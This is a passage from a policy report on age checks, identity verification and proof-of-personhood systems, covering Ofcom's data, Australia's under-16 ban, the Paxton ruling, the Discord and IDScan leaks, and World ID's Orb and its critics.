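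Manby recommends that officials help people without the right papers to resolve their status instead of sending them away. This includes accepting other evidence, offering legal or paralegal help, and allowing appeals to an independent body and the courts. The case for this rests more on legal principle and experience with stateless people than on trials.

An appeal can correct errors that a fallback cannot, such as a wrong nationality in a register. But it helps much less when someone needs food this month, and it puts the work on the person with the least time and money. India's offer of three months to reactivate a disabled ration card has the same drawback, particularly if reactivation requires another biometric check. Since most of the cards cancelled in Jharkhand belonged to real households, officials would do better to visit a household before disabling its card, and to keep supplying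 food until then.

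## Age and identity checks in the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States

Britain, Australia and much of the United States now require age checks for viewing certain websites or opening certain accounts. Since July 2025, sites in Britain have had to confirm that visitors are adults before showing them pornography or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the largest social media platforms since December 2025. About half of American states have passed age-check laws for pornography sites.

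These laws mostly require sites to check only that a visitor is old enough, but sites often do this by collecting documents that also reveal the visitor's identity.

### How sites check age, and whom each method turns away

British law requires age assurance to be "highly effective", which rules out just asking for a date of birth. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom, lists seven methods that can meet this standard. Ofcom hasn't measured how many adults each method wrongly refuses, so the last column below is inferred from how the methods work.

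| Method | How it works | Adults likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID matching | Software compares an uploaded document with a selfie | People without a document, or whose picture the software misreads |
| Facial age estimation | Software estimates age from a selfie | People who look young, or have no working camera |
| Open banking | The user's bank confirms that the user is an adult | People without an online bank account |
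| Credit card check | The site confirms that the user controls a credit card | People who have only a debit card or cash |
| Mobile network check | The phone company confirms that the user is an adult | People who use a phone on someone else's contract |
| Email-based estimation | A provider looks for records linked to the address, for example at banks and utility companies | People with a new address or few household accounts |
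| Digital identity service | The user presents a credential obtained earlier | People who couldn't enrol |

Email-based age estimation is a problem for a dissident who keeps a separate address for her political activity. That address may fail the check because it has no history with a bank or an electricity company. Her everyday address would probably pass, but using it would connect her political account to her real name.

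Document checks have the errors described in the section on Aadhaar, where even the best of five products rejected one genuine person in ten.

Some social media platforms use an eighth method, age inference, which estimates a user's age from activity and account details. Most users don't have to do anything, but the platform has to analyse their behaviour and can't estimate their age until they have used the service for a while. Ofcom left age inference off its list because of doubts about its accuracy. Four of the nine social media services that Ofcom examined used it as their first check, and asked for a face scan, document or other proof when the result was uncertain.

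### Why strict face checks lead back to documents

Facial age estimation accounted for 68% of completed checks on the pornography sites that Ofcom examined. It requires no identity documents, which makes it attractive for people who have none. But the estimates are least useful for people close to the age limit, so Ofcom recommends a "challenge age", like the one British shops use for alcohol. Anyone who appears younger than the challenge age has to prove their age in another way. Services that used a challenge age set it between 20 and 25, most often at 21.

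Suppose a system's age estimates follow a bell curve around a person's true age, with an illustrative standard deviation of three years. The table shows the chance that someone passes on the face scan alone.

| True age | Pass mark of 18 | Pass mark of 21 | Pass mark of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 19 | 63% | 25% | 2% |
| 22 | 91% | 63% | 16% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 95% |

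Raising the pass mark from 18 to 21 stops most of the 17-year-olds who would have got through, but it also sends three-quarters of 19-year-olds to a second check. If that check requires a document or a credit card, a 19-year-old with neither can't get in, even though the site advertises a method that needs no papers. The change would hardly affect a 30-year-old without papers.

### What Ofcom measured after July 2025

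Users completed over 69 million age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The services weren't a representative sample, and some didn't supply figures for the whole period. Completed checks peaked in August and then declined, probably because many sites kept a record of who had already passed.

On average, 57.8% of people who completed a check were assessed as over 18, or over the challenge age where there was one. The other 42% included children, young adults who fell below the challenge age and older adults whom the software misjudged. Ofcom couldn't tell how many of them later passed a second check, so this figure can't be used to calculate a false rejection rate.

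Appeals could give a rough idea of how many adults the checks wrongly refuse, but only six of the 32 services told Ofcom how many appeals they had upheld. Many had no appeals process. About half offered customer support or manual review, while two only let people who failed retry the same method. The services offered three methods on average, which helps people who fail one of them, but five services offered only one.

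Other adults could pass an age check but don't want to try. In an Ofcom survey of people who had given up online pornography because of concerns about proving their age, 94% named at least one worry about personal data. A participant in another Ofcom study supported stricter checks in principle but said, "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website".

### VPNs, unchecked sites and closures

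A virtual private network (VPN) can make a British user appear to be in a country where sites don't have to check ages. The estimated number of people in Britain using VPN apps each day rose from 1.2 million before the rules took effect to 2.2 million afterwards. Ofcom initially said that use had fallen back, and Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK’s Online Safety Act* repeats this, but Ofcom has since changed its data supplier and now finds that the increase lasted. Ofcom can't tell how many of the new users are children. In a survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, 5% said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach something meant for older people, though some may not have wanted to admit it.

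Many people switched to sites without age checks. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had checks, ten blocked British visitors and 26 did neither. The number with checks has been falling since January, because sites without them have become popular enough to enter the top 100. Total visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third, although Ofcom's data misses some VPN use. American studies that Ofcom cites found a similar shift to sites without checks.

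Smaller sites are less likely to comply. In Ofcom's analysis, around 90% of high-traffic pornography sites had age checks, compared with 25% or fewer of low-traffic ones. The fee for each check, a median of about six pence, doesn't seem to be the main reason. A site that earns a little advertising money from each visitor loses more from visitors leaving than from the fee. Ofcom has also opened investigations covering 88 adult services, 73% of which have since added checks or blocked British users.

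Dating companies and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, told Ofcom that costs had led some services to leave Britain or block British users, but they gave few figures. Not every closure was due to age checks. The Hamster Forum, a small discussion site for pet owners, closed in March 2025, when the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content took effect, four months before the children's rules did. Its members lost their forum because of the Act's general legal burden, so a cheaper age check would not have kept it open.

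### Evidence that the checks protect children

Ofcom's best evidence comes from software that tracked the devices of 8- to 14-year-olds with their families' consent. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 8% visited a pornography site in a given month. Half of them visited only sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they saw the check. Five children who visited such sites had also done so in an earlier round of the study, and their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight.

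Four of the five children visited more pornography sites in the second round than in the first, though five children are too few to prove much. One of them, a 14-year-old boy, visited only Pornhub in the first round and 25 sites in the second. Of all the children studied, 4% reached sites that displayed pornography without an age check. Ofcom concludes that age checks work on individual sites but not yet across the whole industry, which seems fair.

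The results for social media are weaker. In spring 2025, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the past four weeks, and late in the year 73% did. But the share who had seen something that upset them, scared them or made them uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24%. Ofcom stresses that none of this establishes cause and effect. Accurate age checks alone wouldn't solve the problem, because platforms also have to find harmful posts and stop recommending them.

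### Verified accounts and the filter for everyone else

Under draft rules set out in Ofcom's *Summary of each section* (2026), Britain's largest user-to-user platforms, known as Category 1 services, must also offer adults the option to verify their identity and a filter for unverified users. When an adult switches the filter on, unverified users can't interact with that adult's posts, and the adult is less likely to see theirs.

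LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026) stresses that verification is optional and that the law doesn't create a general real-name policy. The law firm Wiggin (2026) says Ofcom's draft doesn't specify which attributes a platform must check or how. A scheme must be relevant to its purpose, reliable, clear and inclusive, so that no adult is "unduly excluded". The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) also requires Ofcom to consider whether vulnerable adults are likely to have access to the verification on offer. These provisions could let someone verify without a passport, though each platform will decide for itself.

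People who can't or daren't verify their identity are harmed when other users choose to filter them out. If a quarter of a platform's British adult users switched on the filter, a pseudonymous activist could lose up to a quarter of that audience, and she couldn't reply to them even if they were spreading false claims about her. An activist abroad might be unable to avoid this, because the Act also counts people outside Britain as unverified but requires platforms to offer verification only to adults in Britain.

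David Babbs, of the campaign group Clean Up the Internet, supports verification because he believes that anonymous and fake accounts make abuse easier. He knew of only one study that disputed the link, and it examined a German petition site. The evidence from South Korea and China is more mixed than his account suggests. But a filter on unverified accounts is less intrusive than a real-name law, because people can still speak without verifying, and it gives immediate relief to someone targeted by many abusive accounts. Babbs also accepts that anonymity has benefits. Ofcom gives the example of LGBTQ+ people who want to discuss their sexuality without fear of harassment.

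The draft rules also protect news publishers by generally requiring a Category 1 platform to notify a recognised publisher and hear its response before acting against the publisher's content. The Act requires such a publisher to have a business address in Britain and to publish the name of whoever controls it, so *Harbour News*, the invented outlet in exile, wouldn't qualify.

Neither duty is fully operational. Ofcom's consultation on the drafts closed on 2 October 2026, and MLex's *Major social media platforms face UK duties on content filters, user IDs* (2026) reports that Ofcom expects to issue final codes in 2027.

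### Wikipedia's court challenge

The filter could cause particular trouble on Wikipedia, where strangers constantly edit each other's work. If unverified users couldn't interact with a verified user's contributions, a vandal could get verified, turn on the filter and stop most volunteers from repairing the damage. Wikipedia could avoid this by verifying all its editors, but some editors write about governments or criminals who might want to find them.

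The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, and a volunteer editor challenged the regulations that define Category 1. The High Court dismissed the case on 11 August 2025 (*Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*, 2025). But the judge warned that the decision "does not give Ofcom and the Secretary of State a green light" to significantly impede Wikipedia's operations, as quoted in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. If the rules had that effect, the government might have to change them or exempt some types of service.

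On 10 July 2026, Ofcom told the foundation that Wikipedia was not in Category 1. Ofcom has put it on a list of "emerging" services, which are close to the thresholds, so it could still be moved into Category 1. The foundation calls that possibility an "existential threat", according to MLex's *Wikipedia renews calls for UK online safety rethink despite categorization reprieve* (2026). Ofcom's draft offers some protection because it tells platforms not to apply the filter where it would materially interfere with the core of their service, and Wikipedia could reasonably argue that editing is its core.

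### Australia's minimum age of 16

Australia's law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts, with penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The online safety regulator, eSafety, first focused on ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. These platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by early March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). The number of children who lost access was far below five million, because many children have several accounts and some accounts were inactive.

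In a survey of 898 parents, around seven in ten of those whose children had accounts on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the ban said their child still had one. The most common explanation was that the platform had never asked for proof of age. In a larger study of over 4,000 children and families, described by eSafety (2026), the share of under-16s with a social media account fell modestly, from 52.4% to 42.1%.

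There is much less information about people wrongly blocked. eSafety received some complaints about users aged 16 or over losing access but concluded that this did not appear to be widespread on any platform. It had received about 760 public submissions on all aspects of the law, and had not tested a sample of users in that age group to see how many the platforms refused. Some platforms logged out every Australian user, including adults, and required a check before they could return.

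Australian law requires a platform that asks for government identification, such as a passport or licence, or for the government-accredited digital ID as proof of age to offer a reasonable alternative. This protects people without documents better than a law that leaves the choice of methods to the platform. But an alternative helps only if the person can pass it. Under eSafety's guidance, platforms should follow up a doubtful result with stronger evidence, such as a bank or ID check, and a 16-year-old who looks 15 may have neither a suitable bank account nor a document.

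Some platforms let users attempt the same face check ten or more times, although age-check companies generally recommend a maximum of five. If a 15-year-old has a 20% chance of passing each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 67% after five and 89% after ten. The real figures would be lower because the software tends to make the same mistake about the same face. A low limit keeps out more children but also gives a wrongly rejected 17-year-old with a poor camera fewer chances to take a better picture.

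Britain plans its own under-16 ban, which should take effect in spring 2027. In DSIT's *June progress statement*, a letter to Ofcom, the technology minister asked the regulator to assess by October how platforms could establish that someone is over 16. The minister also asked Ofcom to avoid excluding people without passports or driving licences, according to Mysterium VPN (2026), a VPN company that opposes the ban. Checking that someone is over 16 will be harder than checking that they are an adult, because British 16-year-olds can't hold credit cards and few have the household accounts that email-based age estimation depends on.

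### American state laws and the Paxton ruling

A Texas law requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three on 27 June 2025 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a challenge brought by the pornography industry's trade association. At least 21 other states had similar laws by then, and the total was about 25 by the end of the year.

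The case depended on how strictly the court should examine the law. Earlier decisions had applied "strict scrutiny" to restrictions on what adults may read or watch online, which requires the government to show that no less restrictive method would work as well. The majority held that Texas was restricting children's access to material they had no right to see, and that the burden on adults was only incidental. It therefore used a more lenient test, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It compared the requirement to showing identification to buy alcohol. The three dissenting judges said the law directly burdened adults' access to constitutionally protected speech, and would have applied strict scrutiny.

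The comparison with alcohol is incomplete because a website or its contractor may receive a copy of a licence, whereas a shop assistant only looks at it and hands it back. The ruling also concerned pornography, so it doesn't settle whether state laws on social media accounts or app stores are valid. Those laws block access to a much wider range of speech.

Texas allows age verification through government ID or records such as those of a mortgage, job or education. The second option could help some of the estimated 2.6 million adult US citizens who have no government photo ID. But the poorest of them are the least likely to have a mortgage or a steady job, and undocumented immigrants may be afraid to use either option. There is no good count of the adults in these groups who have failed an age check.

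York and Lalwani (2026), in *When No ID Means No Internet*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), argue that the usual debate about trading a little privacy for children's safety overlooks people who can't verify their age at all. This objection is strongest where a law or website accepts only documents. It is weaker for a British pornography site that offers three methods, although someone can still fail all three, as in the challenge-age example.

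### Age checks that become identity checks

Some of the harms that EFF and others describe come from checking a person's age, and some come from learning or storing their identity. The table compares a facial age estimate that runs entirely on the user's phone, an uploaded document, and a verified social media account.

| Harm | Face estimate on the phone | Uploaded document | Verified account |
|---|---|---|---|
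| Refuses people who are entitled to pass | Yes, mainly those who look young | Yes, including anyone without papers | Yes, depending on the method |
| Creates a copy that can leak | No, if the image stays on the phone | Yes, until someone deletes it | Often |
| Helps authorities trace a pseudonymous writer | No | Yes, if someone keeps a link between document and account | Yes, if the platform keeps the person's name |
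| Lets other users filter out people who haven't done it | No | No | Yes, under Britain's draft rules |

A 19-year-old without identity documents might be unable to enter a site even if the site learned only that its visitors were over 18, as the European Union's age-check app is meant to ensure.

### Discord's leaked identity photographs

The chat service Discord began checking the ages of some British users in 2025. Users whose age the system got wrong could appeal by sending a photograph of an identity document. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach involving 5CA, a customer service contractor, may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs.

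5CA had used the photographs to review age-related appeals, so the people at risk were largely those whose age the automated check had got wrong, or who thought it had. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, told Ofcom that the system involved in what appears to be the same incident wasn't designed for sensitive data. That is probably true, but any fallback for people who fail an automated check has to collect other evidence, and a company that plans only for the automated check may end up storing that evidence in its ordinary support system.

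In February 2026, Discord announced that it would extend its age checks worldwide from March. Every account would have teenage settings until Discord was satisfied that the user was an adult, which users could prove with a face scan or an identity document. Many users objected, often citing the leak. Discord replied that most people would never need to do either, because it could infer that they were adults from details such as account age, a stored payment method and general patterns of activity.

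Later that month, Discord postponed the worldwide rollout to the second half of 2026. It promised more ways to prove age, including credit cards, and more information about its contractors. It also said that any company estimating age from users' faces would have to do so entirely on the user's device.

These changes reduced the sensitive data that Discord would need. But someone who opens a new account for a single sensitive purpose, with no payment card and little activity, gives the inference software almost no data from which to infer their age. A whistleblower who follows ordinary security advice is therefore more likely to face an explicit check than someone who has used the same account for years.

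### The sale of 153 million licence scans

On 1 September 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that a new dark-web service was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences, including that of the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Krebs interviewed people whose licences were for sale and concluded that the images appeared to come from an identity verification company in Louisiana. The FBI's New Orleans office opened an inquiry the same day.

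The figure of 153 million comes from the seller. Krebs found his own licence in the collection and verified several others, but Reuters couldn't independently confirm the source of the data, according to a report reprinted by CertPro (2026). The company, IDScan, later confirmed that someone had accessed customer data on its cloud platform without authorisation, according to OffSeq's *IDScan confirms breach tied to 153 million stolen driver’s licenses* (2026).

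IDScan's clients include the car rental company Hertz, shops, gun dealers, banks and cannabis dispensaries, according to Techlore, so many of the people affected by the leak had probably handed their licence to someone across a counter. Online age checks were not the main source. One journalist found his own licence for sale within hours of renting a car. Some shops now keep a copy of the licence too, which weakens the comparison between online age checks and showing identification in a shop.

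The collection included infrared and ultraviolet images, which document checkers use to look for hidden security features. Criminals could use such images to make more convincing fakes, and verification companies might respond with stricter tests that reject more honest people. Gizmodo's *Identity Verification Is Broken* blames an industry in which people prove who they are by giving third parties permanent copies of sensitive documents.

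Companies don't have to keep those copies for long. One pornography site told Ofcom that its age-check provider keeps face images and identity documents for up to an hour. A social media service said it generally keeps the data for 72 hours and never for more than 30 days. Two other social media services process personal data only on the user's device. Users can't practically check any of this, so they have to rely on audits and regulators willing to inspect the contractors as well as the websites.

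## World ID and other proofs of personhood

A website that only wants to keep bots out could ask users for the personhood credential proposed by Adler and colleagues instead of a copy of their driving licence. The credential would show only that a user is a person who hasn't signed up before.

### One credential per person from each issuer

The issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company, gives each person at most one credential. For example, Amina, an invented activist who posts under a pseudonym, could use hers to join a forum that accepts these credentials.

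1. Amina's phone generates a private key and a public key. The issuer confirms that she is a person who hasn't enrolled before, and lets her add one public key to its list of valid keys. It can record that she has enrolled without recording which key is hers.
2. When she joins the forum, her phone proves that she holds the private key to some key on the list, without showing which one. Ring signatures, the method that hid the cabinet minister among his colleagues, can do this.
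3. Her phone also computes a number from her credential and the forum's name. The same credential always produces the same number at that forum, so the forum can recognise a second sign-up. At any other site it produces a different number, which keeps her activity unlinkable.
4. After a set time the credential expires, or the issuer checks that Amina still has it.

A forum that requires proof of personhood can ban someone without learning their name and stop them from returning with a new account. This helps against abusive users, but it also makes a mistaken ban much harder to escape. Adler and colleagues warn that services could also use this power to enforce controversial rules.

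They want several issuers, so that a person who distrusts one, or is turned away by it, can go to another. They accept that one person might then get three accounts on a service that takes three issuers, because three fake supporters do much less damage than a hundred. But each service decides which issuers to accept, so the forum could still refuse the only credential Amina trusts.

The paper identifies other dangers. If credentials depend mainly on government documents, people in some countries will get them long before others, and refugees may struggle to get or keep them. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics, or keep the necessary equipment out of the country. People who choose not to verify themselves may find their contributions discounted or even labelled as disinformation. If abuse continued among verified users, people might feel pressured to reveal more about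 themselves to show they could be trusted.

Adler and colleagues count a similar pressure on AI agents as an advantage. An agent whose owner is trustworthy has a strong incentive to prove it, so others can treat an agent without proof as suspect. Amina could come under suspicion in the same way, as could the honest owner of an unsigned picture.

Two of the paper's three corresponding authors were affiliated with OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World ID, the largest personhood system. The paper states that it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

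### From the Orb to a proof on the phone

World ID started as Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that gave tokens to people who had their eyes scanned. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, now presents it mainly as a defence against bots and deepfakes. A person gets and uses a full World ID as follows.

1. She goes to an Orb, a spherical device that photographs her face and irises.
2. The system turns the iris pictures into data that it can compare with everyone else's. It splits the data into fragments and gives them to separate operators, who together work out whether she has enrolled before.
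3. If she is new, the system stores her fragments, so that it will recognise her if she tries again. Her phone receives the credential and keeps a signed copy of the Orb's picture.
4. When a service asks whether she is a unique human, the phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof.
5. Some services also want to know that the person holding the phone is the one who enrolled. For this, the app takes a selfie and compares it with the Orb's picture on the phone.

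In a simplified version of splitting, a computer hides the number 7 by picking a random number, say 52, and giving it to one operator and 55 to another. Neither number reveals the secret by itself, but they add up to 107, whose last two digits, 07, are the secret. Operators can do calculations on such fragments and learn only the result.

*BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes World ID's published protocol as secure if every operator follows the rules and no majority of them pool their data. If a majority did, someone with a picture of Amina's irises could find out that she had enrolled, though not from that alone what she had done with her credential.

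| Party | What it sees |
|---|---|
| The Orb | Her face and irises, at enrolment |
| Operators of the uniqueness check | A fragment of her iris data each, and whether she is new |
| Her phone | The Orb's picture, the credential and her selfies |
| A website that asks for proof | That a unique person holds a World ID |
| Other people on a Zoom call | Her video, with a "Human" badge on it |

The last row comes from World ID for Zoom, available to Zoom's business customers since October 2026. The feature compares the Orb's picture, a live selfie and frames from the video call (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*). Amina's colleagues can see the badge even if they don't use World. She can't get it with her camera off, so it is no use to a source who wants to speak on a call without being seen.

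The table may need another row, because Wang and colleagues point to draft specifications that would send face images to a protected cloud server for matching instead of keeping them on the phone. The Orb is also hard to check. World has published its schematics, but Adler and colleagues note that publishing them doesn't fully settle whether a particular device was built honestly.

### 17.9 million people

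In April 2025, World reported 26 million World IDs, but according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*, only 12.35 million of the holders had been to an Orb. The others had just set up the app.

| Date | People verified, according to World or its backers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10 million | Biometric Update |
| April 2025 | 12.35 million | Protos |
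| September 2025 | 16.9 million | Eightco |
| April 2026 | 17.9 million | Axios |

The first figure is from Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. The third is from Eightco (2025), which invests in World's token, WLD, and also gave a target of 100 million within 12 months. Growth instead appears to have slowed sharply. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes the 17.9 million as people who have "signed up", but World had 26 million IDs a year earlier, so the number probably counts only people who have been to an Orb. The 17.9 million are about 0.2% of the world's population, and roughly 1.1 million of them are in North America.

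In October 2026, World made its app available in more than 150 countries, though it may not have Orbs in all of them. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* describes three proofs that the app can hold. "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb, "Proof of Presence" needs only a quick check on the phone, and "Proof of Attributes" uses a government credential to confirm a fact such as age or nationality. A service that accepted any of the three would exclude far fewer people, but only the Orb check is meant to show that someone hasn't registered twice.

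Few people have much to lose yet by not having a World ID. Tinder lets users in Japan and the United States verify that a real person is behind their profile, and the software companies Okta and Vercel are working on ways to confirm that a human approved an AI agent's action. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes a set of tools World has launched for banks, but World had not named any bank as a customer at the launch. World's concert tool is more exclusive, because it helps artists reserve tickets for verified humans, and fans who haven't been verified by an Orb would have to compete for the remaining tickets.

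### Free tokens and regulators' orders

Paying people to enrol is a quick way to build a network, and it has caused World much of its legal trouble. Torpey reports that in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the Worldcoin companies to erase the biometric data they had collected there, because they had used gifts of WLD to win people's consent. In October 2025 the Philippines' National Privacy Commission ordered Tools for Humanity to stop, finding that the tokens amounted to "undue influence" and made users' consent invalid.

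Hong Kong's privacy commissioner objected to the scanning itself, and in May 2024 ordered the project to stop it there after finding the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". World could answer the Kenyan and Philippine complaints by ending the payments, but that wouldn't satisfy the Hong Kong commissioner. Torpey also reports that authorities in Spain and Portugal halted World's data collection in March 2024, and that Indonesian authorities suspended the project in May 2025. Adler and colleagues mention that governments have since lifted some of the earlier restrictions on World.

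These orders protect people from giving up permanent data for a token that has lost around 95% of its peak value. They also prevent residents who want a World ID from getting one at home while an order is in force. If foreign websites began to require a World ID, the orders would shut those residents out.

World is now enrolling people through their employers. Its sales material for Zoom offers to set up an Orb in a client's office, and several financial firms plan to keep one in theirs. An employee may find it harder to refuse her boss than to turn down a free token, so the Kenyan court's concern about consent still applies.

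### People an Orb can't serve

Enrolling at an Orb requires no passport, only an iris scan, and nearly everyone has irises. A stateless person who could never pass a document check might therefore enrol in minutes, which is the best argument for biometric proof of personhood. Personhood credentials of any kind could also help people whom detectors mistake for bots. Adler and colleagues give the example of a man who lost his fluent speech after a medical incident and now talks through an AI voice. Companies' phone filters keep flagging him as a scammer.

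Other people gain nothing from this because they live too far from an Orb. One of the 23 people interviewed for *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust* (Ide and Sharma, 2025), a woman on the American west coast, said that travelling to have her irises scanned was "not practical". The journey is presumably much harder for someone in a rural area of a poor country. In April, World was planning more Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles.

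Some people cannot be scanned because they have lost their eyes or have eye injuries. A scan can also falsely match a person to someone else in the database. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) assumes an error rate of 1 in 100,000 for a single iris, typical of the technology approved for Aadhaar. At that rate, each new applicant's iris would falsely match about 10,000 others in a database of a billion people.

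Requiring both irises to match makes false matches much rarer. If errors in the two eyes were independent, the chance of a false match with any one person would fall to 1 in 10 billion. At that rate, the system would wrongly reject about 1 honest applicant in 560 as a duplicate with 17.9 million people enrolled, and nearly 1 in 10 with a billion enrolled. World's own error rate may be far lower, but at any given rate, wrongful rejections become more likely as more people enroll. They are also unusually hard to appeal, because the applicant has to prove that she has never enrolled.

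Losing a phone can be as bad as never having enrolled. World's app asked users to back up their accounts to Google Drive, and Ide and Sharma thought people who didn't complete the backup could be left stuck. An ordinary website would let them open a new account, but an issuer that allows only one credential per person has to establish that the old one is gone. This is harder when the issuer protects users' privacy by knowing less about them. Short expiry dates limit the damage because the person only has to wait for the next renewal.

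People who refuse biometrics on principle also have a reasonable case. Someone can replace a stolen password but not her irises, and she has to decide now whether to trust every future owner of the system. If a service accepts only the Orb's proof, she must either have her irises scanned or go without the service.

### Renting out a credential

The cryptography shows that someone has access to a valid credential, but not who decided to use it. A holder can therefore verify an account and sell it to a stranger, and the one-per-person rule only limits how many accounts the stranger can get from that holder.

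Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services let people use a credential without limits. Bots already send CAPTCHAs to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. The underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, by one estimate they cite.

Suppose a company wants 10,000 accounts to praise its products on a site that allows one account per credential. It would have to find 10,000 people willing to let it use their credentials. If it paid them, say, $20 each, the accounts would cost $200,000, whereas without the limit software could create them for almost nothing. That price would stop most spammers, but a government that wanted to influence an election could easily afford it.

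The person who rents out her credential risks more than the price suggests. If the company breaks the site's rules, the site can suspend her credential, and she then can't open her own account. People who need $20 are the most likely to accept such an offer, so a rule intended to stop fake crowds could end up excluding poor people who rented out their credentials.

Repeated face checks make renting more awkward, because the buyer needs the holder to come back for each check. But they help only when a service runs them. On Zoom, one successful check keeps the badge on an account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days.

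Handing an account to an AI agent takes even less effort. A person could verify a dating profile herself and then let an agent use it to run a romance scam. The dating service would have to look for indirect signs, such as activity at all hours. Adler and colleagues reply that one fake suitor does less harm than thousands.

World doesn't want to prevent this kind of delegation in general. In an October 2026 post about letting people pass their proofs to agents, it argued that websites may block agents that can't show a person is behind them. A World ID would then mean that a person is behind the account, even if software writes every word. That would still be enough to enforce a limit of, say, four concert tickets per person, but it would be much less reassuring to someone who wants to know whether a friend she made online is human.

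### Coercion and fake tokens

A violent partner or a local boss might order people to hand over their credentials. Ford borrows a defence from research on electronic voting. At enrolment, each person enters a private booth, where a machine prints one real token and several fakes. Only she knows which is real. She gives a fake to whoever is threatening or bribing her, and later votes with the real one. Votes cast with fake tokens don't count, but they look the same as real votes to the person who demanded the token.

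If someone is watching her too closely even for that, she can use the real token inside the booth to pass her vote to a person she trusts, then leave with only fake tokens.

Fake tokens could work well for secret ballots, and they would also discourage buyers, who could never be sure whether a token was real. They are less promising for social media, because a buyer who tries to open an account with a fake token will immediately find out that it doesn't work, unless the site is willing to run accounts that nobody else can see.

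### Papers, friends and gatherings

Issuers can stop people from enrolling twice by relying on biometrics, identity documents, people who vouch for each other, or events that everyone has to attend at the same time.

| Basis | People it leaves out | How someone could get extra credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | Those without papers, or whose government refuses them | False papers or a bribed official |
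| Biometrics | Those far from a device, whom it misreads, or who refuse | An altered appearance or a compromised device |
| Vouching | Newcomers and people with few contacts | A separate circle of friends for each identity |
| In-person events | Those who can't travel, get time off or gather freely | Organisers who invent attendees |

Documents are the most practical starting point because so many people already have them. ID systems in at least 132 countries support some form of digital verification for services offered in person, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*. British Columbia already issues a credential similar to the one that Adler and colleagues describe. People without documents face the obstacles described in the section on Aadhaar. Amina's difficulty is that the issuer might be the government she criticises. In a well-designed system, officials would learn only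 that she has a credential, but she would have to believe that before she dared to use it.

Vouching requires no identity papers. BrightID, for example, has users meet in online verification parties and build up connections. But Ford identifies a basic flaw in vouching. Amina's friends can confirm that she exists, but they can't know whether she has another account under another name, vouched for by other friends.

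Researchers have tried to find fake accounts by looking for suspicious clusters of connections between accounts. This requires everyone to disclose whom they know, which for a dissident could be more dangerous than disclosing her name. It can also mistake a small, isolated community for a group of fakes. Even ordinary users have trouble. One BrightID reviewer quoted by Ide and Sharma found it hard to connect with enough people. Another system, Proof of Humanity, asked people to submit public videos of their faces, which excludes anyone in hiding.

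Ford prefers "pseudonym parties", an idea he first published with a colleague in 2008. People gather in an enclosed space before a deadline, when the organisers close the entrances. As people leave, an organiser scans one code from each person's phone. Everyone can count the people and compare the total with the published list of codes. Nobody shows identification, and people may wear masks. Organisers in different cities close the doors at the same moment so that nobody can attend more than one event. The token each person receives lasts until the next event.

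He gives this method full marks for inclusion, equality, security and privacy, the only method on his list to get them, though he admits that his comparison is informal and subjective. The mark for inclusion looks generous. His own standard refers to "able-bodied" people, and housebound people can't attend. Simultaneous events would also fall in the middle of the night in some countries. He suggests varying the times and letting people who have to work prove where they were by location tracking, but a dissident could hardly accept being tracked. He also concedes that prisoners and residents of authoritarian surveillance states may be unable to take part. In many of the countries where anonymous tokens would be most valuable, a crowd of masked people collecting them would attract the police.

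Since each method leaves out different people, a service that accepted several methods would exclude fewer people. A refugee with no papers might be able to use an iris scan, and someone who refuses an iris scan might have a passport. Amina could choose the issuer she fears least. The service would have to tolerate a few people having several accounts, as Adler and colleagues propose.

### What 23 users wanted

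In October 2024, Ide and Sharma interviewed people, mostly in the United States and Europe, about personhood credentials. They showed each participant a short video about the credentials, discussed six uses for them, from banking to social media, and asked the participant to sketch better designs.

Some participants saw clear benefits. A woman who earned money from online surveys thought bots were taking survey places from her, and a gamer was tired of playing against them. Others feared that issuers would gain too much power, or couldn't tell what happened to their data. One participant had heard of World ID but preferred email or traditional checks, because she knew what data those services kept.

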